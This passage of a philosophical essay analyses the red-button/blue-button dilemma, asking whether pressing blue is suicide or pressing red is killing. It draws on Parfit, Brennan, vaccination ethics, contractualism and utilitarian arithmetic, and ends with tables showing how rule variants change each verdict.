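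One commenter on LessWrong argued that because these puzzles have the same payoffs, we must give the same answer to all of them, and that it would be irrational to risk death because of a label on a button. Others replied that the wording affects what people will do, which in turn affects what you should do. This reply seems right. At the blender, nearly everyone will stay outside, so stepping in would kill you and save nobody. With the scientist, most people will probably press "PEACE", so doing the same is fairly safe and could help protect the others. Someone who stays out of the blender but presses "PEACE" isn't inconsistent, provided he changes his answer because he expects other people to change theirs.

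The wording can also change how many people will make mistakes. Urban's toddler must press a button and may well press blue, whereas a toddler near the blender is safe if he stays where he is. In the life-vest story, it is also hard to imagine anyone taking off his vest by accident. The blender and life-vest stories therefore leave out the people whom many blue-pressers most want to save.

Some variations on LessWrong also change the payoffs. In one, people who take the blue pill can spit it out if too few others take it, so blue is no longer dangerous. In another, a ruling party orders every shopkeeper to display a poster and punishes those who refuse, unless at least half refuse. If everyone obeys, nobody gets punished, but the party gets its way. This version is more like the stag hunt, because the shopkeepers have something to gain by refusing together.

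In another variation from the Motte thread, each person chooses a button for a random stranger, and a different stranger chooses for him. The arithmetic is the same as before. If the chooser expects a 60% blue share, with the same standard deviation of 10 points, choosing blue saves about 1.2 other people on average and carries a 16% risk of causing one death. The contributor who proposed the variation thought an altruist would choose red, because that guarantees the stranger's survival, but this leaves out the other people blue could save. However, the risk of death now falls on the stranger, who hasn't been asked whether he wants to take it.

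## Is pressing blue suicide, and is pressing red killing?

Pressing blue is not suicide for most people who would do it, and pressing red is not killing for most people who would do it, although supporters of each button often describe the other that way. Most of the examples below assume that the person choosing expects 60% of the world to press blue, give or take 10 percentage points. Pressing blue then gives him a 16% chance of dying and saves about 1.2 other people on average.

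### Does the blue presser mean to die?

Someone who presses blue hopes for a blue majority, in which case everyone lives, including him. He doesn't intend to die, so his death wouldn't be a suicide on the intention test. Durkheim's broader definition doesn't cover him either, because it requires him to know that he will die, and he faces only a 16% chance of death.

Whether pressing blue is suicide is less obvious when the person knows that blue will lose. *Hot-Button Issue* (2026), a blog post, imagines a game with seven players. Harry chooses last, after hearing that four people have pressed red and two, Jill and Tom, have pressed blue. If he presses blue, he will die with Jill and Tom and save nobody. The post calls this "actively suicidal", and Durkheim would agree. On the intention test, whether it is suicide depends on Harry's reason. If he presses blue in order to die with his friends,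 he intends to die. If he does it because he promised Jill he would and won't break his word, he is more like the martyr who refuses to recant.

An ordinary blue presser is more like the rescuer in the surf than the climber, because he takes the risk for other people. But he stands to save only 7.6 times as much life as he risks, compared with 500 times for the rescuer, and his own chance of dying is about one in six, as in Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers.

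Kreuder explains how a critic of pressing blue could use Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices. It would be cowardly to stand by while a thief took an old woman's purse, but reckless to charge at him if he pulled out a gun. On this view, pressing blue is reckless because it makes other people only very slightly safer.

But it isn't clear that the benefit is small. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that it is a mistake to ignore tiny chances when many lives are at stake. His example is a nuclear engineer who disregards every one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe. If there are many reactors, each with many parts that could fail on any day, there will soon be a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, a 1 in 3.3 billion chance of saving 4 billion people is well worth having. However, the engineer doesn't risk his own life by being careful,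 and the real objection to pressing blue is the danger to the person who presses it.

If someone considering blue expects 60% of people to press it, the danger seems proportionate, since he can expect to save more than one person and will probably live. If he expects 30%, he will almost certainly die without saving anyone, and it would be very hard to find the proportionately grave reason that double effect requires. Mill would still have left the choice to him.

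### Who needs rescuing?

A common complaint is that blue pressers save only one another. If nobody pressed blue, nobody would need saving, so blue pressers seem like people who have all jumped into a river to rescue each other. Walsh (2026), in *One Button, Two Button, Red Button, Blue Button*, points out that pressing red doesn't in itself harm anyone. He thinks it is legitimate in a thought experiment to assume that everyone understands the rules, makes no mistakes, and knows that the same is true of everyone else. On those assumptions the complaint is fair, because everyone could press red and survive.

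Tim Urban's version rules out those assumptions, because toddlers have to press a button too. In *Red button or blue button dilemma*, another thread on the Straight Dope message board, a contributor says that many children, people who struggle with logic and "general do-gooders" could not bring themselves to press red even after it was explained to them. The contributor adds that people never choose anything unanimously. Some people will therefore be in the river from the start. A commenter on *Red vs blue* thinks everyone should press blue if people can hit the wrong button by accident, to protect those who do, and red if such accidents are impossible.

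This reply is weaker than it sounds. If 300 million children pressed blue without understanding it, they would be only 7.5% of the about 4 billion people whom a pivotal blue vote would save. Most of the rest would be adults who chose blue. Pressing blue therefore saves about 0.09 of these children on average, at a 16% risk of dying oneself. Someone who wanted to save only the children, and who valued each of their lives as much as his own, would press red. He would have reason to press blue only if more than about 525 million people were going to press it without a real choice.

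The case for blue thus depends on also counting the volunteers, and it seems right to count them. Mountain rescuers go out even for a climber who ignored the guidebook, and most of the volunteers had a better reason for taking their risk than he did. A man who jumps into a river after a drowning child is worth saving even though he was safe on the bank, but he can't reasonably insist that everyone else on the bank jump in after him.

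*Red button or blue button dilemma* also says that pressing red would condemn children the contributor knows and loves. This is hardly true of any particular child. If a father's toddler presses blue and blue loses, the toddler will die whichever button the father pressed, unless his vote was pivotal, which has a 1 in 3.3 billion chance. If the toddler presses red and blue loses, the toddler will live, but will have no father if he pressed blue. If the toddler is equally likely to press either button, the chance that the toddler presses red and blue loses is about 8%. A father who thought only of his own child should therefore press red. The good he does by pressing blue is spread over everybody's children.

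Kreuder reports another argument for blue, which is that if all the blue pressers died, the survivors would be calculating people who put themselves first. This would be a bad result, but it is an odd reason to press blue, because if blue loses, each considerate person who pressed it leaves one fewer considerate person among the survivors.

### Ducking, shielding and voting

The red presser doesn't need anyone to die. If everyone else presses red too, he is just as safe and nobody dies, which is what most red pressers say they want. The deaths of blue pressers are therefore at most a foreseen side effect of pressing red, unlike the deaths that the terror bomber needs.

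The red presser does not use anyone as a shield either, since he would survive even if nobody pressed blue. *Hot-Button Issue* suggests that pressing red feels like free riding because red pressers are safe even if blue wins. But a free rider benefits from something other people paid for, such as a bus service. Although the red presser may be very glad if blue pressers save his sister, his own safety does not depend on them.

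Pressing red is more like stepping out of a bullet's way when someone is standing behind you. Someone who presses red stays out of the blue group, which is safe only if it is large enough. Still, pressing red seems more active than stepping aside. One way to test this is to suppose that people could press neither button and be safe. If blue needs more than half of the population, doing nothing hurts blue's chances exactly as much as pressing red does, so pressing red is only declining to help. If blue needs more than half of the votes cast, pressing red hurts blue's chances more than doing nothing does, so it looks like doing harm. Urban's rules require everybody to press a button, so we can't tell from them which comparison to use.

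The same difficulty arises with vaccination. *How Mandatory Can We Make Vaccination?* observes that some arguments for compulsory vaccination treat people who refuse it as an active threat rather than as people who merely decline to help. Which description is right depends on what we compare their behaviour with. Someone who already thinks that people may go about their normal business will tend to say that those who refuse vaccination harm no one.

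Pressing red leads to 1.2 more deaths among other people on average, which is more than a thousand times the expected harm that the speeding driver does to the pedestrian. Avoiding a 16% risk to oneself is a poor excuse if pressing red counts as doing harm, but if it counts as declining to help, most people would say that nobody has to take such a risk for strangers. Declining to help seems the better description, because whoever set up the buttons created the danger, and the red presser doesn't direct it at anybody. But this is a judgement about a very artificial case, and someone who understands the rules could still see pressing red as a vote for other people's deaths.

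### Free choices and unfree ones

Each side blames the other for the deaths, with some justification. In the main example in *Hot-Button Issue*, Jill, Tom and Harry press blue and die, while Jack, Dick, Jane and Sally press red and live. The three who died would have lived if the other four had pressed blue, but each of the three would also have lived by pressing red.

English criminal law would lean towards red's supporters, because it normally treats a victim's free and informed choice as the only cause of his death. Jill knew that she might be in the minority, and she could have made herself safe without anyone's help. Her complaint is much weaker than a pedestrian's against a speeding driver. She was trying to rescue others, and the law often lets a rescuer hold someone responsible despite her free choice. But that person is the one who created the danger, in this case whoever built the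 machine.

The fact that someone freely chose to press blue can't be a complete defence of pressing red. Suppose that Sally votes last and knows that the other six have split evenly. She will live whichever button she presses, but Jill, Tom and Harry, who pressed blue, will die unless she presses blue too. Hardly anyone would think that their choice justified her pressing red. The danger of pressing blue normally justifies pressing red, but Sally isn't in any danger.

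A toddler who presses blue hasn't accepted the risk of dying, and neither has a colour-blind man who thought he was pressing red. A red presser can't defend his choice by saying that they accepted it, so he has to rely entirely on the danger he would face by pressing blue. That defence weakens as the danger falls. If he expects 80% of people to press blue, pressing it himself would give him only about a 1 in 740 chance of dying and would still save about 1/45 of a life on average.

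*Red and blue pills* (2024), a blog post about the version with pills, sets out the possible answers to how many deaths each person is responsible for. Each person who chose blue is responsible for one death, his own, or for none if risking one's life for others is blameless. Each person who chose red is responsible for all the deaths, an equal share of them, or none. In the game with seven players, each red presser would thus be responsible for three deaths, three-quarters of a death, or none. The post favours counting all three deaths against each red presser, and concludes that people who choose red are evil.

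Parfit showed that dividing a joint result into equal shares leads to mistakes. Suppose that four people are about to save a hundred trapped miners and don't need help. You could join them, or you could save ten other people by yourself. If you join, your equal share is twenty lives, but the ten will die and no more miners will be saved. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) makes the same point about two people who save two lives that neither could have saved alone. Each rescuer should count both lives, since both would have been lost without him.

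When four people press red and three press blue, any one of the four could have saved all three by switching. Each red press therefore made a difference of three lives, though dividing the deaths equally among the red pressers would assign each only three-quarters of a death. When five press red and two press blue, no single red presser could have saved anybody, though the same division would assign each two-fifths of a death. None of them knows the count when he presses, which seems a good reason to judge each person by the risks as he saw them rather than by how the vote turned out.

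A reader of *Red and blue pills* suggested that blue pressers share the blame for each other's deaths, because each chose blue partly in the belief that others would. This is unconvincing if people only press a button, since the votes are private and nobody can follow anyone's example. The objection is stronger against people who campaign for blue. If a man persuades a million people to press blue and it falls short with 49% of the vote, he is much more responsible for the deaths than someone who pressed blue without telling anyone, though he may still have been right to campaign.

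### What the red pressers do together

Blue's supporters can admit that no single red vote is likely to matter and still object to what the red pressers do as a group. Parfit gives the best-known argument of this kind. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so he would have died even if one of them hadn't fired. If we looked only at the effects of each act, we would have to say that neither X nor Y did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

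Suppose that 5 billion people press red and 3 billion press blue. No single red presser could have changed the result, but the 3 billion died because so many people pressed red. If X and Y together killed the man, it may seem that the red pressers together killed the 3 billion.

But it is hard to say who belongs to the group. The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore defined the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the button example, any billion and one of the 5 billion red pressers could have prevented the harm by switching, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit noticed this problem in a case where five people stand on a platform to save some miners and four would have been enough.

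The definition also covers only harm to other people. The smallest group that could have saved a particular blue presser by acting differently is the blue presser himself. Red's supporters will say that this is their point, and it is a fair one if the blue presser was an adult who knew the rules, but ridiculous if he was a toddler.

According to Björn Petersson, an act might belong to a harmful set because of how it relates to the other acts, or because it has some causal connection to the harm other than making a difference to it. Red pressers vote in private, without the kind of plan that relates the acts of gang members to one another. But their votes all count towards the same total, so the second criterion would include them. It would also include a man who pressed red by mistake, although nobody would blame him.

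Parfit also gave a fuller principle for a case in which a thousand torturers each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse. Roughly, each torturer acts wrongly if he knows that they will cause great suffering if enough of them press, and believes that enough of them will. This principle gives strange results for red pressers. Someone who expects 60% of people to press blue doesn't believe that enough others will press red to cause deaths, so the principle doesn't imply that he acts wrongly by pressing red. Someone who expects only 30% to press blue does believe that enough others will press red, so the principle seems to imply that he acts wrongly, even though pressing blue would almost certainly kill him and save no one. The torturers could stop without sacrificing anything, so the principle makes no allowance for what someone would have to sacrifice to avoid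 taking part in harm.

Parfit later gave up the collective argument. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that he had been mistaken and that "we never need to appeal to these effects". He thought that two people can together do worse than they could have done, even if each does the best he can given what the other does. But groups don't make decisions, so the practical question is always what each person should do on the evidence he has.

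Parfit compared outcomes to a landscape in which better outcomes are higher ground. When a group is in a flat valley, one person who tries alone for the better outcome achieves nothing but does no harm, so everyone should try if there is the slightest chance that enough others will. When the group is on a lower peak, anyone who tries alone makes things worse. Parfit observed that even a small burden on those who try turns the first situation into the second. For example, if too few people are going to vote for the better candidate, each extra person who goes to the polls for her has wasted a journey. Pressing blue also belongs to the second situation, because when blue is going to lose, each extra person who presses it dies without saving anyone.

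This doesn't mean that everyone should press red. Parfit describes ten miners trapped together in one of two shafts, with water rising. We can close one floodgate that saves all ten if they are in shaft A, another that saves all ten if they are in shaft B, or a third that saves nine wherever they are. If the shafts are equally likely, we should close the third gate, even though one of the others would certainly have been better. Pressing blue is similar. At an expected share of 60%, pressing red will almost certainly turn out at least as well as pressing blue, because a vote for blue does good only if it is pivotal. But in the very unlikely case that it is pivotal, it saves 4 billion people, so a person who counts every life equally should still press blue.

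### Keeping one's hands clean

In *Voting Ethics*, the political philosopher Jason Brennan defends a collective principle that does take into account the burden of refraining. He imagines a hundred people about to shoot an innocent child at the same moment, each with a shot that would be fatal. They invite you to fire the 101st. The child will die whatever you do, but most people think you shouldn't join in. Brennan explains this by the Clean Hands Principle, that people should not take part in collectively harmful activities when refraining would be little burden to them. He uses it to argue that people who haven't thought carefully about politics shouldn't vote, since they can easily stay at home.

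In *A libertarian case for mandatory vaccination* (2016), Brennan applied the principle to people who refuse vaccines. He argued that they take part in collectively imposing an unjust risk of harm, and that governments may therefore compel them to accept certain vaccines. A collective principle is useful here because one more refusal adds hardly any risk when enough others are immune. *Kantian political philosophy, coercion, and public health* notes that refusers usually harm vulnerable people indirectly, by collectively helping a disease to circulate.

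*Libertarianism and Collective Action* (2018) objects that the firing squad is a poor model for vaccination. Each shot would have been enough to kill the child, which alone explains why it is wrong to fire, but a refusal to be vaccinated isn't enough to infect anyone. In the article's closer comparison, many people each send a harmless piece of code to a website, which is at risk of damage only when enough of them do it. The article concludes that the principle can justify compulsion only when the population's immunity is close to falling below the level that prevents outbreaks.

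A red press can't kill anyone without billions of others, so if the clean-hands principle applies to it at all, it applies when the vote is likely to be close. But red pressers can reply that refraining is not a minor burden, because the only way to avoid pressing red is to press blue, which might kill them. Brennan says that if the firing squad threatened to kill you as well, it "might be excusable" to shoot the child. Red pressers face a smaller threat, but pressing red is also a much less serious act than shooting a child.

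Pressing red is therefore rarely wrong under this principle. Red pressers may contribute to a disaster when the vote is close, but pressing blue is then very dangerous. If blue is far ahead, pressing blue is fairly safe, but the red pressers probably won't harm anybody. Even when blue's expected share is 80%, pressing blue carries a 1 in 740 chance of death, which is a lot to ask compared with the burden of going out to vote on election day.

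Vaccination is also a misleading comparison because a vaccine normally protects the person who takes it, as well as others, whereas pressing blue endangers the person who does it. A closer parallel would be a vaccine that killed everyone who took it unless more than half of the population did. Few people would want a government to make that compulsory unless it could be sure that nearly everyone would obey.

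*Collective Harms from Bad Voting or Abstaining* (2010) raises the possibility that Brennan's principle also implies a duty to vote. If people mustn't contribute to a bad result that they can't affect alone, perhaps they must also contribute to a good one. Brennan denies that there is a duty to vote, and in *Polluting The Polls* he says that requiring all citizens to vote well demands too much of them. He can hold that people have a duty not to vote badly without having a duty to vote, because they are free to abstain. In the button dilemma they can't abstain, so a duty not to press red would be a duty to press blue.

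### What the formal views require

Contractualism gives different answers depending on whether we ask about a rule for everyone or one person's choice. *The moral obligation to be vaccinated* describes a similar split over vaccines. Someone who refuses a vaccine seems unable to justify this to people the disease could easily kill, but he might reply that his own refusal adds only a negligible risk. If everyone who understood the buttons followed a rule of pressing red, 300 million children would die, and they could reasonably reject that rule. Nobody would die if everyone who understood followed a rule of pressing blue instead, and nobody would have any reason to reject it.

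But nobody can count on everyone else to follow the rule. An ex ante contractualist, who compares people's prospects one by one, must then weigh one person's 16% chance of dying if he presses blue against what his vote does for each of the others. His blue vote improves any other blue presser's chance of survival by at most 1 in 3.3 billion. None of them has a complaint nearly as strong as his, and contractualists don't let them add their complaints together, so on this view he may press red.

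Self/other utilitarianism adds together harm to oneself and harm to others. Under this theory, an act is wrong if some alternative is better in total, both when the agent is counted and when the agent is left out.

| Expected blue share | Gain to others from pressing blue | Agent's expected loss | Gain in total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 lives | 0.16 | 1.05 lives | Must press blue |
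| 30% | 0.27 lives | 0.98 | −0.71 lives | May press either |

At 60%, blue is better both for others and in total, so pressing red is wrong. At 30%, blue is better for others but red is better in total, so neither is wrong. The answer changes at about 37%. Just above that, the theory requires a person to press blue even though he would have roughly a nine in ten chance of dying, which most people would find far too demanding. Below 37%, the theory is very permissive, since it lets a person press blue for a vanishingly small benefit to others.

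Under Scheffler's personal prerogative, a person may press red if the gain to others from pressing blue is no more than M times his own expected loss. This requires an M of at least about 7.6 at 60% and at least 4 at 50%. Someone who thinks M is 5, just enough to permit the bystander to refuse to die for five workmen, would have to press blue at 60% but could press red at 50%. If M is 500, the value needed to permit the rescuer to stay on the beach, pressing red is permissible at both shares.

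All this treats pressing red as declining to help. If pressing red is instead a way of doing harm, the prerogative can't justify it without also justifying many murders, as Shelly Kagan showed. The formula also covers only when a person may put himself first, not whether he may press blue at 30%, when he would be giving up more than anyone else could expect to gain.

Small changes to the rules can reverse some of these verdicts. In one variant, everyone except infants understands the game, and the machine presses blue for every infant. In another, blue is an optional hazard, like the war in *Red vs blue* but without any hotheads who are bound to go, so anyone who stays out is safe and hardly anyone is likely to go in. In a third, a last voter knows how the others have voted, as Sally and Harry do. Except in the first row, the table compares each variant with the ordinary dilemma at an expected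 blue share of 60%.

| Variant | Principle | How its verdict changes | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine presses blue for infants | People answer for the risks they freely take | It clears red pressers when everyone who presses blue chose to, but not of the infants' deaths | The infants didn't choose anything |
| Blue is an optional hazard | Proportionality in double effect | Blue goes from defensible to reckless | Nobody needs rescuing at the start, and too few people will go in to protect each other |
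| Blue is an optional hazard | Self/other utilitarianism | Blue goes from required to optional | At a very low blue share, going in costs more than it gives to others |
| Sally knows that her vote decides | Scheffler's prerogative | Red goes from permitted, if M is at least 7.6, to forbidden whatever M is | Saving the other three costs her nothing |
| Sally knows that her vote decides | Clean hands | Red goes from allowed to wrong | She can refrain at no cost |
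| Harry knows that blue has lost | Self/other utilitarianism | Blue goes from required to optional | Blue is worse in total, but no worse for the others |
| Harry knows that blue has lost | Proportionality in double effect | Blue goes from defensible to wrong | His death would save nobody |
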